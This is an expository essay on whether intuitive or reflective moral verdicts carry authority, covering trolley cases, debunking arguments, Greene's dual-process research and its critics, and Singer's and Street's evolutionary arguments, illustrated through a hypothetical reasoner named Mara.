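# Intuitive and reflective moral judgments: debunking arguments and which verdict has authority

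## One person, two moral verdicts

A moral intuition is a moral verdict that seems true to someone without conscious inference. A person's intuitions sometimes conflict with the verdicts they reach by thinking a case through, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about which deserve more weight. Some try to settle the conflict with debunking arguments, in which they trace a belief to its cause and conclude that a belief with such a cause lacks support. In most of the well-known examples, they trace intuitions to natural selection or emotional reactions. But reasoning also has causes, and critics have used the same form of argument against it.

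### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the debate focuses on two imaginary cases. Both are based on a puzzle by the philosopher Philippa Foot about the driver of a runaway trolley, and *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) presents both in their classic form.

In the switch case, you are walking beside a trolley track. A trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get out of its way. Its brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. You can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson judged that you may throw the switch.

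In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track, and the trolley is again heading for five workmen. Only a very heavy weight dropped in its path will stop it, and the only one within reach is a very fat man leaning over the railing next to you. If you shove him lightly, he will fall onto the track and stop the trolley, but it will kill him. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that pushing him would be impermissible.

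Thomson's evidence was an informal poll of people she talked to. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, similarly reports that most people accept hitting the switch and reject pushing the man. He uses the wording from brain-imaging studies by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, but those studies make the participant the trolley's driver, and some philosophers think a driver is permitted to do things a bystander is not.

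Suppose Mara hears the switch and footbridge cases for the first time. She immediately judges that she may throw the switch and that pushing the man would be wrong. Then she spends an hour reflecting. At first she thinks pushing is wrong because it uses the man's body as a tool. But in Thomson's loop variant, the side track leads back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because the one workman's body stops it, and Mara agrees with Thomson that she may turn the trolley there too. Next she wonders whether pushing is wrong because it involves touching him. But to her, as to Thomson, toppling him by wobbling the handrail seems no better than shoving him, so touch cannot be what matters. That leaves Thomson's own explanation, that toppling someone off a bridge infringes a right of his whatever happens next, while sending a trolley down another track does not in itself infringe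 anyone's right. Mara accepts this difference but finds it too slight to decide between one death and five, so she concludes that pushing the man is permissible.

Thomson would reject the last step, and so will many readers. But Mara is at least honestly trying to find out what separates the cases, and her reasoning leaves her with two opposed verdicts on one act.

### Intuition and reflection

Psychologists usually define intuitions by the process behind them. Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition, "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with no awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred anything. Kauppinen argues that philosophers identify intuitions mainly by their intended role as starting points for moral inquiry that need no further proof. The two usages overlap considerably,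 but a discovery about quick judgments in general may not apply to everything a philosopher would call an intuition.

A reflective judgment is the moral verdict a person holds after conscious reasoning about the case, the reasons and similar cases. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defines reasoning partly by its having steps, at least a few of them conscious. He adds that some steps may be unconscious and that bias can enter at any of them. So "reflective" describes how Mara reached her verdict and doesn't guarantee that the verdict is good. Reflection also doesn't have to change a verdict. If Mara had thought for an hour and still found pushing wrong, her judgment would have been reflective, with the same content as her intuition. The philosopher John Rawls uses the term "considered judgment" for one made calmly, with adequate information and without an obvious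 source of error, whether it is intuitive or reflective.

Mara's first reaction may persist after she changes her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, some philosophers regard intuitions as seemings, the intellectual counterpart of how things look, and deny that seemings are beliefs. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Likewise, pushing the man may still seem wrong to Mara after she has come to believe that it is permissible. She is not contradicting herself, but she still has to decide what to make of the appearance.

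### What the contrast is not

Intuitions can concern principles as well as particular cases, because people can find a principle evident without reflecting on it or inferring it from anything. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than any other's. Someone who finds this plainly true on hearing it has an intuition about a principle. Sidgwick inferred a form of utilitarianism from this principle and a companion one.

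In 2008, as Berker reports, Thomson reversed the judgment of the switch case that she had published more than twenty years earlier. She reached her new verdict by reflection, arguing that a bystander may not turn the trolley, although the driver may. The argument, as Oxford University Press summarises it for students, gives the bystander a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto herself. Doing so would be admirable, but morality does not require it. If she turns the trolley onto the workman instead, she sacrifices him to do a good deed when she could have sacrificed herself, and that is unacceptable. But if it is unacceptable when she has three options, it should also be unacceptable when she has only the original two.

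A second mistake is to equate intuition with emotion. Kauppinen points out that a fluent speaker understands an ordinary English sentence instantly, through unconscious processing that she cannot control and that need not involve any feeling. Some theorists think that moral intuitions work the same way. On their "moral grammar" view, people judge a described action by unconsciously applying rules, much as they apply the rules of their native language. Kauppinen is not persuaded that such rules would be a source of moral knowledge, but the view is at least a coherent account of quick verdicts that do not come from emotion. Conversely, slow thought may depend on feeling. Haidt recalls David Hume's argument that we can learn through reason that an act will kill many innocent people, but reasoning cannot lead us to reject the act unless we care about them. Mara's hour of calm comparison may depend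 throughout on her sympathy for the five.

The last confusion is between the intuitive–reflective distinction and the deontological–consequentialist one, and Mara's story could encourage it. Her first verdict on the footbridge fits moral theories built on duties and rights, and her second fits theories that look to the best overall outcome. Greene calls such verdicts characteristically deontological and characteristically consequentialist, respectively. His dual-process theory holds that fast automatic processes and slow controlled ones both produce moral verdicts and can conflict. It links deontological verdicts to the fast processes and consequentialist verdicts to the slow ones. This link is an empirical hypothesis, not part of what the terms mean. Mara's immediate judgment that she could throw the switch is an intuitive verdict on the consequentialist side, and Thomson's 2008 verdict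 is a reflective one on the deontological side. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, challenges the hypothesis with a neuroimaging study in which intuitive and counterintuitive judgments had similar neural correlates whether their content was utilitarian or deontological.

The labels "consequentialist" and "deontological" are also less clear-cut than they seem. Berker notes that Greene classes a judgment as consequentialist if basic consequentialist principles easily justify it, but as deontological if it favours the sort of conclusion that sets deontologists apart. The judgment that the driver may turn the trolley counts as characteristically consequentialist, even though nearly all deontologists agree with it.

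### Evidential and personal authority

The question of which of Mara's verdicts is authoritative is two questions, because a verdict can have two kinds of authority. It has evidential authority to the extent that it is good evidence about whether pushing the man is right. It has personal authority to the extent that it represents Mara by expressing what she values.

A verdict can be good evidence about what is right without expressing a person's own values, or express her values without being good evidence. Suppose Mara has good reason to think that a colleague's judgment in medical ethics is better than hers. If he tells her that a certain operation would be wrong, she gains evidence about the operation but does not yet gain a value. If she merely defers to him, the verdict still expresses what he cares about. Now suppose that she cares far more about her brother than about strangers, and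 that natural selection gave her this partiality for reasons unconnected with moral truth. That may weaken the claim that her brother's welfare really matters more, but it does not show that the attachment isn't hers.

Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that objecting to an evaluative belief because its source does not track the truth presupposes objectivism, the view that there is an evaluative truth independent of our attitudes. If our ultimate concerns are themselves the source of values, they have nothing further to track, and the objection loses its force. Mara could reject objectivism and still wonder whether her first reaction or her later conclusion is closer to what she cares about. So even a successful debunking argument would answer only the question about evidence, not the question about what she cares about, unless someone added a premise connecting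 the two.

Such a premise is sometimes available. If Mara wants above all to do what is really right, then news about which verdict is better evidence will affect which one she is willing to stand by. But this connection depends on her having that overriding wish. A person who cared more about loyalty than about being right could hear the same news and still stand by the same verdict.

Anyone who has to act on Mara's behalf, such as a relative making decisions for her in hospital, needs a view about personal authority. So do the designers of value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people value from their choices, statements or feedback and then act on the result. If a value learner's data included both of Mara's verdicts on the footbridge, its designers would need to have decided how it should treat the conflict.

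### The form of a debunking argument

Kahane sets out the structure that debunking arguments share:

- Causal premise: some process X explains a person's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true. Kahane's plainest example is a person who flips a coin to decide what to believe. A more familiar one is the doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite if he had done that.

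The causal premise is harder to establish than it seems, because every belief has causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane observes that if Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this does not count against the theory. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, adds that a person raised among flat-earthers would have believed that the earth is flat, which does not undermine anyone's actual belief that it is round. As Kahane puts it, the debunker has to show that the off-track process leaves no room for one that tracks the truth. Telling Mara that her horror at shoving people comes from her upbringing would therefore not be enough, because her upbringing might have taught her to notice something that matters, such as that the man on the bridge has not agreed to die. A belief may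 also have begun badly but later acquired good reasons that now sustain it.

Egeland finds the epistemic premise too vague as it stands, because nobody can apply it with confidence without an account of what tracking the truth involves. One candidate is that a belief fails to track the truth if the person would have held it even if it were false. Egeland rejects this as a general test, using an example from the philosopher Roger White. Jurors who have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match justifiably believe that the defendant is guilty, so they must also be justified in believing that nobody framed him by planting all the evidence. Yet if somebody had framed him that way, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and still believed that nobody had. Egeland concludes that no single defect is common to all successful debunking arguments, and that each depends on its particular causal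 story. If that is right, the obvious failure of coin-flipping to track the truth lends little support to an argument about evolution or emotion, whose proponents must show what is wrong with that particular source.

A successful debunking argument supplies an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop treating something as evidence but not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a neighbour tells Mara that the library is open on Mondays, and she then learns that he was reading from an old leaflet. She can no longer rely on his word, but she has learned nothing to suggest that the library is closed, as she would if she found the doors locked on a Monday afternoon. *Debunking arguments* (Korman 2019) describes a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet until she discovers that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. She should give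 up the beliefs, although they might all be true by chance. On Korman's account, a debunker can also allow that a belief was justified until the person learned where it came from.

Debunking is therefore, as Kahane says, purely negative. If someone debunks Mara's intuition that pushing the man is wrong, she loses that reason for thinking it wrong but does not gain a reason for thinking it permissible. Her later verdict may now look better by comparison, but its support still has to come from her hour of reasoning, which may itself have a debunking explanation. If both verdicts were debunked, she would have to suspend judgment.

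Mara's first verdict might also have support that does not depend on the intuition, perhaps from Thomson's appeal to the man's rights. However, Thomson recommended her account partly because it allows the acts that seem clearly permissible and rules out those that seem clearly impermissible. Kahane warns that a principle cannot rescue a debunked intuition if people believe the principle because of that intuition. Mara could therefore rely on the man's rights only if she had a reason to believe in them that did not come from her reaction to cases like the footbridge.

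## Do fast and slow thinking give different moral verdicts?

Greene's dual-process theory is probably the most influential explanation of why people accept hitting the switch but reject pushing the man. It links deontological verdicts to automatic processes and consequentialist verdicts to controlled ones. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, specifies that the automatic processes are emotional responses, and calls the consequentialist verdicts "utilitarian". On this account, pushing the man triggers a strong negative emotional response, and hitting the switch a weaker one or none. In the footbridge case, the response conflicts with the controlled processes that favour saving the five, and usually overrides them.

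Berker explains that Greene and his colleagues use "emotional" and "cognitive" in special senses. They call processing emotional if it uses representations that directly motivate a person to act or hold back, and "cognitive" if its representations are neutral and do not automatically trigger any behaviour. Emotional processes tend to be quick and limited to one kind of subject matter, while "cognitive" ones tend to be slow, flexible and usable on any subject. Psychologists often call the fast kind System 1 and the slow kind System 2.

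The theory predicts that cases like the footbridge will produce more activity in brain regions associated with emotion, and that cases like the switch will produce more in regions associated with reasoning and self-control. It also predicts that people who approve of pushing the man will take longer to answer than people who disapprove, because they first have to override an emotional response.

### Brain imaging

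Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks oxygenated blood in the brain as a sign of neural activity. The signal is too noisy to learn much from a single pair of cases, so Greene and his colleagues needed many dilemmas of each type. They classed a dilemma as "personal" if the action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group without deflecting an existing threat, and as "impersonal" otherwise.

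Their first study, published in 2001, had two experiments, each with nine participants. Participants lay in a scanner and had 46 seconds to read each dilemma and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". In the second experiment, they answered 22 personal, 19 impersonal and 20 non-moral dilemmas. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that researchers associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which are active in tasks that need working memory.

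Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that this comparison is between scenarios, not answers. The result suggests that reading about pushing someone is more upsetting than reading about flipping a switch. That could be true even if people who approved of pushing and people who disapproved had the same brain activity while deciding.

The second study came closer to testing the theory. In *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment* (2004), Greene, Nystrom and colleagues scanned 32 new participants and added the data from nine earlier ones. This time they compared different answers to personal dilemmas that people found difficult, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save many townspeople. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when participants approved of the harmful act than when they rejected it, as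 the theory predicts. The anterior cingulate, which many researchers think monitors conflict between responses, was more active in difficult personal dilemmas than in easy ones.

But the posterior cingulate, one of the regions Greene's 2001 study linked to emotion, was also more active when participants gave consequentialist answers. Berker takes this as a sign that emotion contributes to those answers too. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, replies that the paper reporting this activity contained 43 imaging findings, many of them hard to interpret, and that he had predicted the dorsolateral result. He adds that the posterior cingulate takes part in a wide range of cognitive tasks. This last point weakens his own 2001 evidence, which treated activity in that region as a sign of emotion.

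Quinlan and Cohen make the same complaint about the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in working memory and in decision-making generally. They also note that the 2004 paper did not report extra activity in emotional regions when people rejected the harmful act. The evidence offered for that half of the theory was the comparison between scenarios.

### The response times and the dilemmas

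The prediction about timing also seemed to hold in 2001. Participants took 6.8 seconds on average to call the act in a personal dilemma "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to call it "inappropriate". In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the data dilemma by dilemma. The personal set included cases such as an architect deciding whether to push his hated boss off a building to be rid of him. Such acts would save no lives, and participants rejected them quickly, with fewer than 5 per cent approving. Once McGuire's team removed these cases, the difference in response times disappeared. Greene called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and accepted that the response times had given his theory no support.

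Other dilemmas besides the architect case were odd too. Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional moral philosophers which of the dilemmas set a deontological option against a consequentialist one. By Berker's count, a majority of the five found such a choice in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. Quinlan and Cohen put the figures at 48 per cent of the personal dilemmas and 45 per cent of the impersonal ones in the adjusted set that a later study of patients used. On either count, more than half of the dilemmas did not pose the choice that the theory is about.

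Greene replies that the philosophers' test was too strict because it didn't count a judgment as utilitarian if anything besides maximising utility could also justify it. He adds that he and his colleagues meant only some of the dilemmas to include a utilitarian option. The second point is a fair defence, but it also means that comparing all the personal dilemmas with all the impersonal ones is a poor test of the theory.

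The personal–impersonal distinction also fails to fit a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can swing them clear, but the tray will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may do it, although the act meets every condition for a personal dilemma. Greene now rejects his original distinction and has proposed "personal force" as a replacement. He insists that the dual-process theory never depended on the original distinction. Emotion could drive the verdict on the footbridge even if nobody yet knew which feature of the case triggers the emotion.

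Quinlan and Cohen object more generally that experimenters see only a yes or a no and infer the reasoning from it. If half the participants approve of an act and half disapprove, they might be using two kinds of reasoning, making many errors with one kind, or answering at random. The objection is strongest against researchers who treat a "yes" as proof that someone reasoned about consequences. It is weaker against those who interfere with a process and observe how the answers change, because they are testing the link between process and answer.

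### Thinking under load

Greene and his colleagues ran an experiment of that sort after learning of the flaw in their response-time evidence. *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (2008) used only dilemmas in which the harmful act had a clear consequentialist rationale and people tended to disagree. Participants read each dilemma as it appeared on a screen letter by letter. In the load condition, they also pressed a key whenever they saw a 5 in a stream of digits running beneath the text. If consequentialist judgments need controlled thinking, the digit task should interfere with them.

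The load slowed participants' consequentialist judgments but had no significant effect on the speed of their deontological ones. However, it did not make consequentialist judgments less common. The philosophers Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, found this puzzling, because interfering with the cause of a judgment should make that judgment less common as well as slower. Greene's team suggested that participants had pushed through the interference. Roskies and Sinnott-Armstrong objected that this makes sense only if participants already knew they wanted to reach the consequentialist answer.

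Greene denies that the unchanged frequency counts against his theory. He says that a drop would have been an even stronger result, but that his theory still best explains the slowing. However, his team had predicted slower judgments, rarer judgments or both, so any of these three outcomes would have counted as a success.

Greene reports a later analysis of the same data, in which he and his colleagues divided the participants by how often they gave consequentialist answers. Without a second task, those who often gave such answers were faster with them than with deontological ones, while those who rarely gave them were slower. A second task delayed consequentialist answers in both groups, so these answers seem to use some limited mental resource. But for the first group, approving of the harmful act does not look like a late correction of an initial "no". Greene suggests that some additional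 process speeds these people up, and leaves it to future research to identify.

Other researchers have since looked for the missing effect on frequency, with mixed results. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon had participants hold a pattern of dots in memory while they judged a dilemma. Under heavy load, fewer participants would kill one person to save five, but load made no difference when the act would save five hundred. Quinlan and Cohen mention critics who read the same data as evidence that people under load pay more attention to the number of lives. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) lists further experiments in which load made consequentialist choices less common, including one in which participants memorised strings of digits.

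In the largest of these tests, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Gustav Tinghög and colleagues made 543 people answer under time pressure and 559 after a delay. The hurried group gave consequentialist answers 48.6 per cent of the time and the delayed group 45.3 per cent, a difference that was not significant and ran against Greene's prediction. The team also found no significant difference between 143 people under cognitive load and 168 who were not, though this comparison could have missed a small effect. The time-pressure result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need time to reach a consequentialist verdict.

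### Patients with brain damage

The best evidence for the theory comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is involved in emotion. In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested six such patients on dilemmas adapted from the imaging studies. According to Greene, the patients made about five times as many consequentialist judgments as the comparison group. Their intelligence was intact, with a mean IQ of 106, but all six had weak bodily responses to emotional stimuli and moderate to severe impairments of empathy.

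When Kahane and Shackel objected to the dilemmas, Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed the five that the two philosophers had approved. The patients still gave significantly more consequentialist answers. The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza raised a second objection. They noticed that the damage extended into part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which on Greene's theory produces consequentialist judgments, so damage there should have made those judgments rarer. In reply, Greene cites two other studies whose patients had no observable damage to that region. One repeated the Koenigs result with a new group. In the other, by Mario Mendez and colleagues, patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that impairs emotion, were three times as likely as others to accept pushing the man off the footbridge.

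Evidence from healthy people supports the same conclusion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment by Giovanna Moretto and colleagues, who measured how much participants sweated, a sign of emotional arousal, as they considered dilemmas. Healthy participants who sweated less were more willing to endorse harm for the greater good. The ventromedial patients showed no such reaction when they endorsed it.

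Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential to memory. These patients approved of consequentialist options significantly less often than the comparison group, and their skin responses were stronger than normal. In both groups of patients, then, the verdict varied with the strength of the emotional reaction.

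However, "blunted emotion" does not fully describe the ventromedial patients. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that the patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did in the ultimatum game, where a player can accept a share of some money or reject it and leave both players with nothing. A person whose only problem was a lack of feeling should have accepted the offers.

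The patient studies are good evidence that emotion helps produce the usual verdict on the footbridge case, but weaker evidence that careful reasoning produces the consequentialist one. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that ventromedial patients decide these dilemmas faster than healthy people. Greene can explain the speed by saying that the patients have no emotional response to override, but this implies that people can reach a consequentialist verdict quickly once the opposing emotion is gone.

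### First answers and second answers

All these experiments compare answers between people or between conditions. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys, in *The intuitive greater good* (2019), compared two answers from each person. Participants in their four studies first gave the answer that came to mind, as fast as they could, then thought the dilemma over and answered again. If consequentialist verdicts come from correcting a deontological intuition, most people who end with a consequentialist verdict should have begun with a deontological one. Quinlan and Cohen give approximate shares for the first three patterns below, and the last share is the remainder.

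| First answer | Second answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Consequentialist | 74% |
| Deontological | Consequentialist | 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Consequentialist | Deontological | 5% |

Reflection therefore changed the verdict in about one case in six. Of the people who ended with a consequentialist answer, 87.5 per cent had given it from the start. This is strong evidence against the idea that people normally reach consequentialist verdicts by correcting a first intuition.

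When people did change their minds, though, they moved towards the consequentialist answer about twice as often as away from it. About half of the initial deontological answers changed, compared with roughly one in sixteen of the consequentialist ones. A defender of Greene could say that reflection has the effect he predicts on people who start with the deontological answer. But some of this imbalance would appear even if reflection favoured neither side. When most people lean one way, most hasty slips will be towards the less popular answer, and people who correct them will seem to be converting to the majority view.

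The figures also come from dilemmas in which about 85 per cent of final answers were consequentialist. Most people give the opposite answer about the footbridge, so changes of mind like Mara's may be more or less common there than in these dilemmas. The general pattern also appears outside moral dilemmas. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys used the same method in seven studies of economic games and again rejected the view that people have to deliberate to correct their first inclination.

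### Encouraging people to reflect

People who are inclined to reflect tend to give more consequentialist answers. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites studies that found this in people who enjoy reasoning, have larger working memories or do well on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. It also cites a study of the test with a conflicting result. These correlations do not show that reflection changed anyone's verdict, since reflective people might have different intuitions to begin with. The fast consequentialist answers in Greene's load data give that possibility some support. Greene counts the working-memory study, by Adam Moore and colleagues, as evidence for his view, but Moore's team concluded that their data did not support the idea that people must override an emotional response to endorse killing.

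A better test is to make people reflect and see what changes. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made participants' answers more sensitive to moral norms, such as a rule against killing. It had no effect on their sensitivity to consequences or on any general preference for acting or holding back. On the simplest version of the dual-process theory, reflection should have increased sensitivity to consequences.

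Measuring these sensitivities separately requires a mathematical model, and Quinlan and Cohen object that such models assume that anyone who attends to a norm will always give the answer it recommends. Even so, the result gives us reason not to assume that reflection always favours the same kind of verdict. People who reconsider a dilemma may count the lives again, while those who have to find reasons may find it easier to think of a rule. Thomson did neither when she changed her mind about the bystander at the switch, but reflection still moved her towards the deontological verdict.

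### Conflicting intuitions in one person

Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that a single person tends to have intuitions on both sides of long-standing philosophical questions, including the dispute between deontology and consequentialism. He therefore thinks it is often wrong to infer from the contrast between a first and a second answer that each person has one intuition, which reflection then keeps or replaces.

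Knobe's main example is a town that forbids people to make music at home after midnight if they live within 50 feet of anyone else. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Knobe reports feeling at once that she had broken the rule and that she had not. In experiments with cases like this, where someone breaks the letter of a rule but not its purpose, more participants judge by the letter, but a substantial number judge by the purpose. Knobe finds similar splits over whether an android copy of a person could feel pain and whether people in a deterministic universe have free will.

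Split answers would also appear if different people had different intuitions, so they cannot settle the matter alone, and Knobe describes the existing evidence as "somewhat indirect and inconclusive". There is more direct evidence for moral dilemmas. In *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), Michał Białek and De Neys gave participants some dilemmas in which deontological and consequentialist considerations conflicted and others in which they agreed, while a second task occupied their attention. Even people who gave deontological answers were less confident and found the decision harder when the considerations conflicted. The second task did not weaken this effect, so they seem to have noticed the consequentialist side without deliberating. Białek and De Neys infer that fast thinking produces both intuitions. Lower confidence might only mean that people sensed a difficulty, but it is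 hard to see what they sensed if they had no intuition in favor of saving the five lives.

Knobe adds that one process may generate a person's intuitions while a separate one selects an answer when they conflict. If so, a rapid yes or no shows only which intuition was selected. Along with her immediate "no" to pushing the man, Mara may also have had a weaker sense that five deaths are too many. Her hour of thought may have strengthened that sense rather than created the case for pushing.

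### How separate the verdicts are

Greene has since given up part of his original theory. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that critical assumptions behind fast-and-slow models are poorly conceived, in moral psychology and elsewhere. In his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene says there is a compelling case against the idea that fast and slow processes compete in these dilemmas. He still thinks there is strong evidence, most notably from patients with brain damage, that distinct processes generate conflicting emotional and rational responses. He concludes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

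On the revised view, Mara's two verdicts do not correspond to the two processes. Both processes could have been at work in her first few seconds and throughout the hour. Her verdicts still differ in that she reached one before reasoning and the other after it, but we cannot tell from a verdict's timing or content which process produced it.

Kahane gives another reason for doubt, arguing that the supposed evidence for controlled processing in utilitarian judgment probably reflects a kind of moral deliberation that is in serious tension with a utilitarian outlook. Mara's reasoning fits this suggestion well. She spent most of her hour asking whether pushing the man uses him as a tool and whether it infringes his rights, and a strict utilitarian would have considered both questions irrelevant.

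Mara also compared several variants of a case and tested a principle against each of them, a kind of reflection that the experiments barely study. Greene's first participants had 46 seconds to read a dilemma and answer it. Reflection like Mara's might change verdicts more often than a second look at the same dilemma does, or in a different direction. Its slowness would not make it correct, however, and De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that slow thinking is right by definition.

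## The evolutionary argument against moral intuitions

To decide which of her verdicts to believe, Mara would need to know both which process produced each one and whether either process is a good guide to what is right. Some philosophers think evolutionary theory can help with the second question. Those who make a selective argument hold that natural selection explains certain intuitions, such as the aversion to pushing the man, in a way that discredits them, but that people reach other moral principles by reasoning. Those who make a global argument hold that selection has influenced all our moral judgments, including the ones we reason from.

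### Singer's selective argument

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that we react differently to the switch and footbridge cases because of how our ancestors lived. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling, or clubbing with a stick or stone. Singer thinks we evolved immediate emotional responses to this kind of violence, and that the thought of pushing a man off a bridge triggers them. The thought of throwing a switch does not, because people have been able to kill that way for only a century or two, too short a time to affect our inherited emotions.

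Singer explains partiality in a similar way. Hume observed that people tend to love their own children most, then their nephews, then their cousins, and strangers least, and that our sense of duty follows the same order. Hume could not explain this order, but evolutionary theory lets Singer do so. People share more genes with close relatives than with distant ones, so genes that dispose people to favour close relatives are more likely to spread.

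Singer does not claim that an attitude is wrong because it evolved. He criticises the Social Darwinists for treating the direction of evolution as a guide to moral progress, and it would be just as mistaken to treat it as a guide to moral error. His point is that if an intuition is merely left over from our evolutionary history, it is unclear why it should carry any weight. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

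1. Natural selection explains why people have certain moral intuitions, including the aversion to close-range violence and the preference for kin.
2. Selection is an off-track process for these intuitions, because it favours whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not it is true.
3. If an off-track process explains an intuition, the intuition is not good evidence about what is right.
4. So these intuitions are not good evidence about what is right.
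5. People accept some other principles, such as that everyone's good matters equally, because of reasoning and not because of selection.
6. So these principles keep whatever support they had.

The first four steps are a standard debunking argument, and the last two make it selective. Singer anticipates the objection that his own verdict on the footbridge also depends on an intuition, that five deaths are worse than one. He replies that this intuition is a "rational intuition", like Sidgwick's axiom about the point of view of the universe, and does not seem to come from our evolutionary past. Selection between whole species is too slow and rare to have much effect, so our ancestors gained no evolutionary advantage from caring about strangers merely as fellow humans.

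Singer also had psychological evidence for step 5. In Greene's first study, people who approved of pushing the man seemed to take longer to answer, and Singer inferred that they had felt the usual emotional response and then reasoned their way past it. McGuire's reanalysis removed that evidence, so step 5 now depends more on the claim about evolution. Singer concedes that it is hard even to say what it would mean for a moral judgment to have a rational basis. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because it is the only way to avoid moral scepticism, which is a reason to hope it succeeds but doesn't show that it will.

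Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer later applied the argument to a problem Sidgwick left unsolved. Sidgwick thought it rational to pursue everyone's good and also rational to pursue one's own, but he could not say which should prevail when the two conflict. Their solution, as Kahane (2014) reports in *Evolution and impartiality*, is that evolution undermines moral views that give weight to self-interest or partiality but cannot threaten the principle of universal benevolence.

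### Is the aversion to pushing an adaptation?

Singer's causal account doesn't explain why selection would have made us reluctant to kill strangers. The philosopher Hauskeller (2015) finds it hard to see what purpose such reluctance could have served 50,000 years ago. He argues that our evolutionary heritage should, if anything, have left us fairly unconcerned about harming strangers, and he dismisses the explanation of our reaction to the footbridge case as "pseudo-scientific hogwash". Singer makes the problem worse by saying that selection gave us no general concern for strangers, since the man on the footbridge is a stranger.

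Singer could reply that the aversion evolved to keep peace within the group. Most people within arm's reach of our ancestors were from their own group, so an aversion to shoving people could have spread without distinguishing between friends and strangers. This is plausible, but it makes our reaction to the footbridge case a by-product of an aversion that evolved for a different purpose. If Singer can explain our reluctance to kill a stranger this way, a critic can try to explain our general concern for strangers as a by-product of sympathy for family and friends.

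The philosopher Butterfill uses evolutionary history to divide intuitions differently. In teaching notes, he compares moral intuitions with intuitions about how objects move, which are reliable only in situations that were common and important for our ancestors. He thinks moral intuitions are probably reliable about sharing food in small bands but not about trolley problems, because people have rarely had to decide whether to harm one person to save others. On this view, Mara should distrust her quick verdicts on both the switch and the footbridge.

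Butterfill counts a long evolutionary history in favour of an intuition, while Singer counts it against. An animal that misjudged where a falling rock would land was likely to be hurt, so selection favoured accurate physical intuitions. But an ancestor with false beliefs about the ethics of sharing food would have done just as well as one with true beliefs, if both shared in the same way. Unless successful cooperation is somehow connected to moral truth, Butterfill's comparison between moral and physical intuitions does not support the reliability of even the most familiar moral intuitions.

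### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that realists cannot explain this connection. She defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include our desires, feelings of approval and judgments about what we have reason to do. Realists think that Hitler was morally depraved, and that this would be true whatever anyone thought about it, even after reflection.

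Street first argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. People in very different cultures judge that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would seek out predators and attack their young, and so would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem motivated to protect their offspring and to help those who have helped them. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, we might not blame a male for killing another male's offspring.

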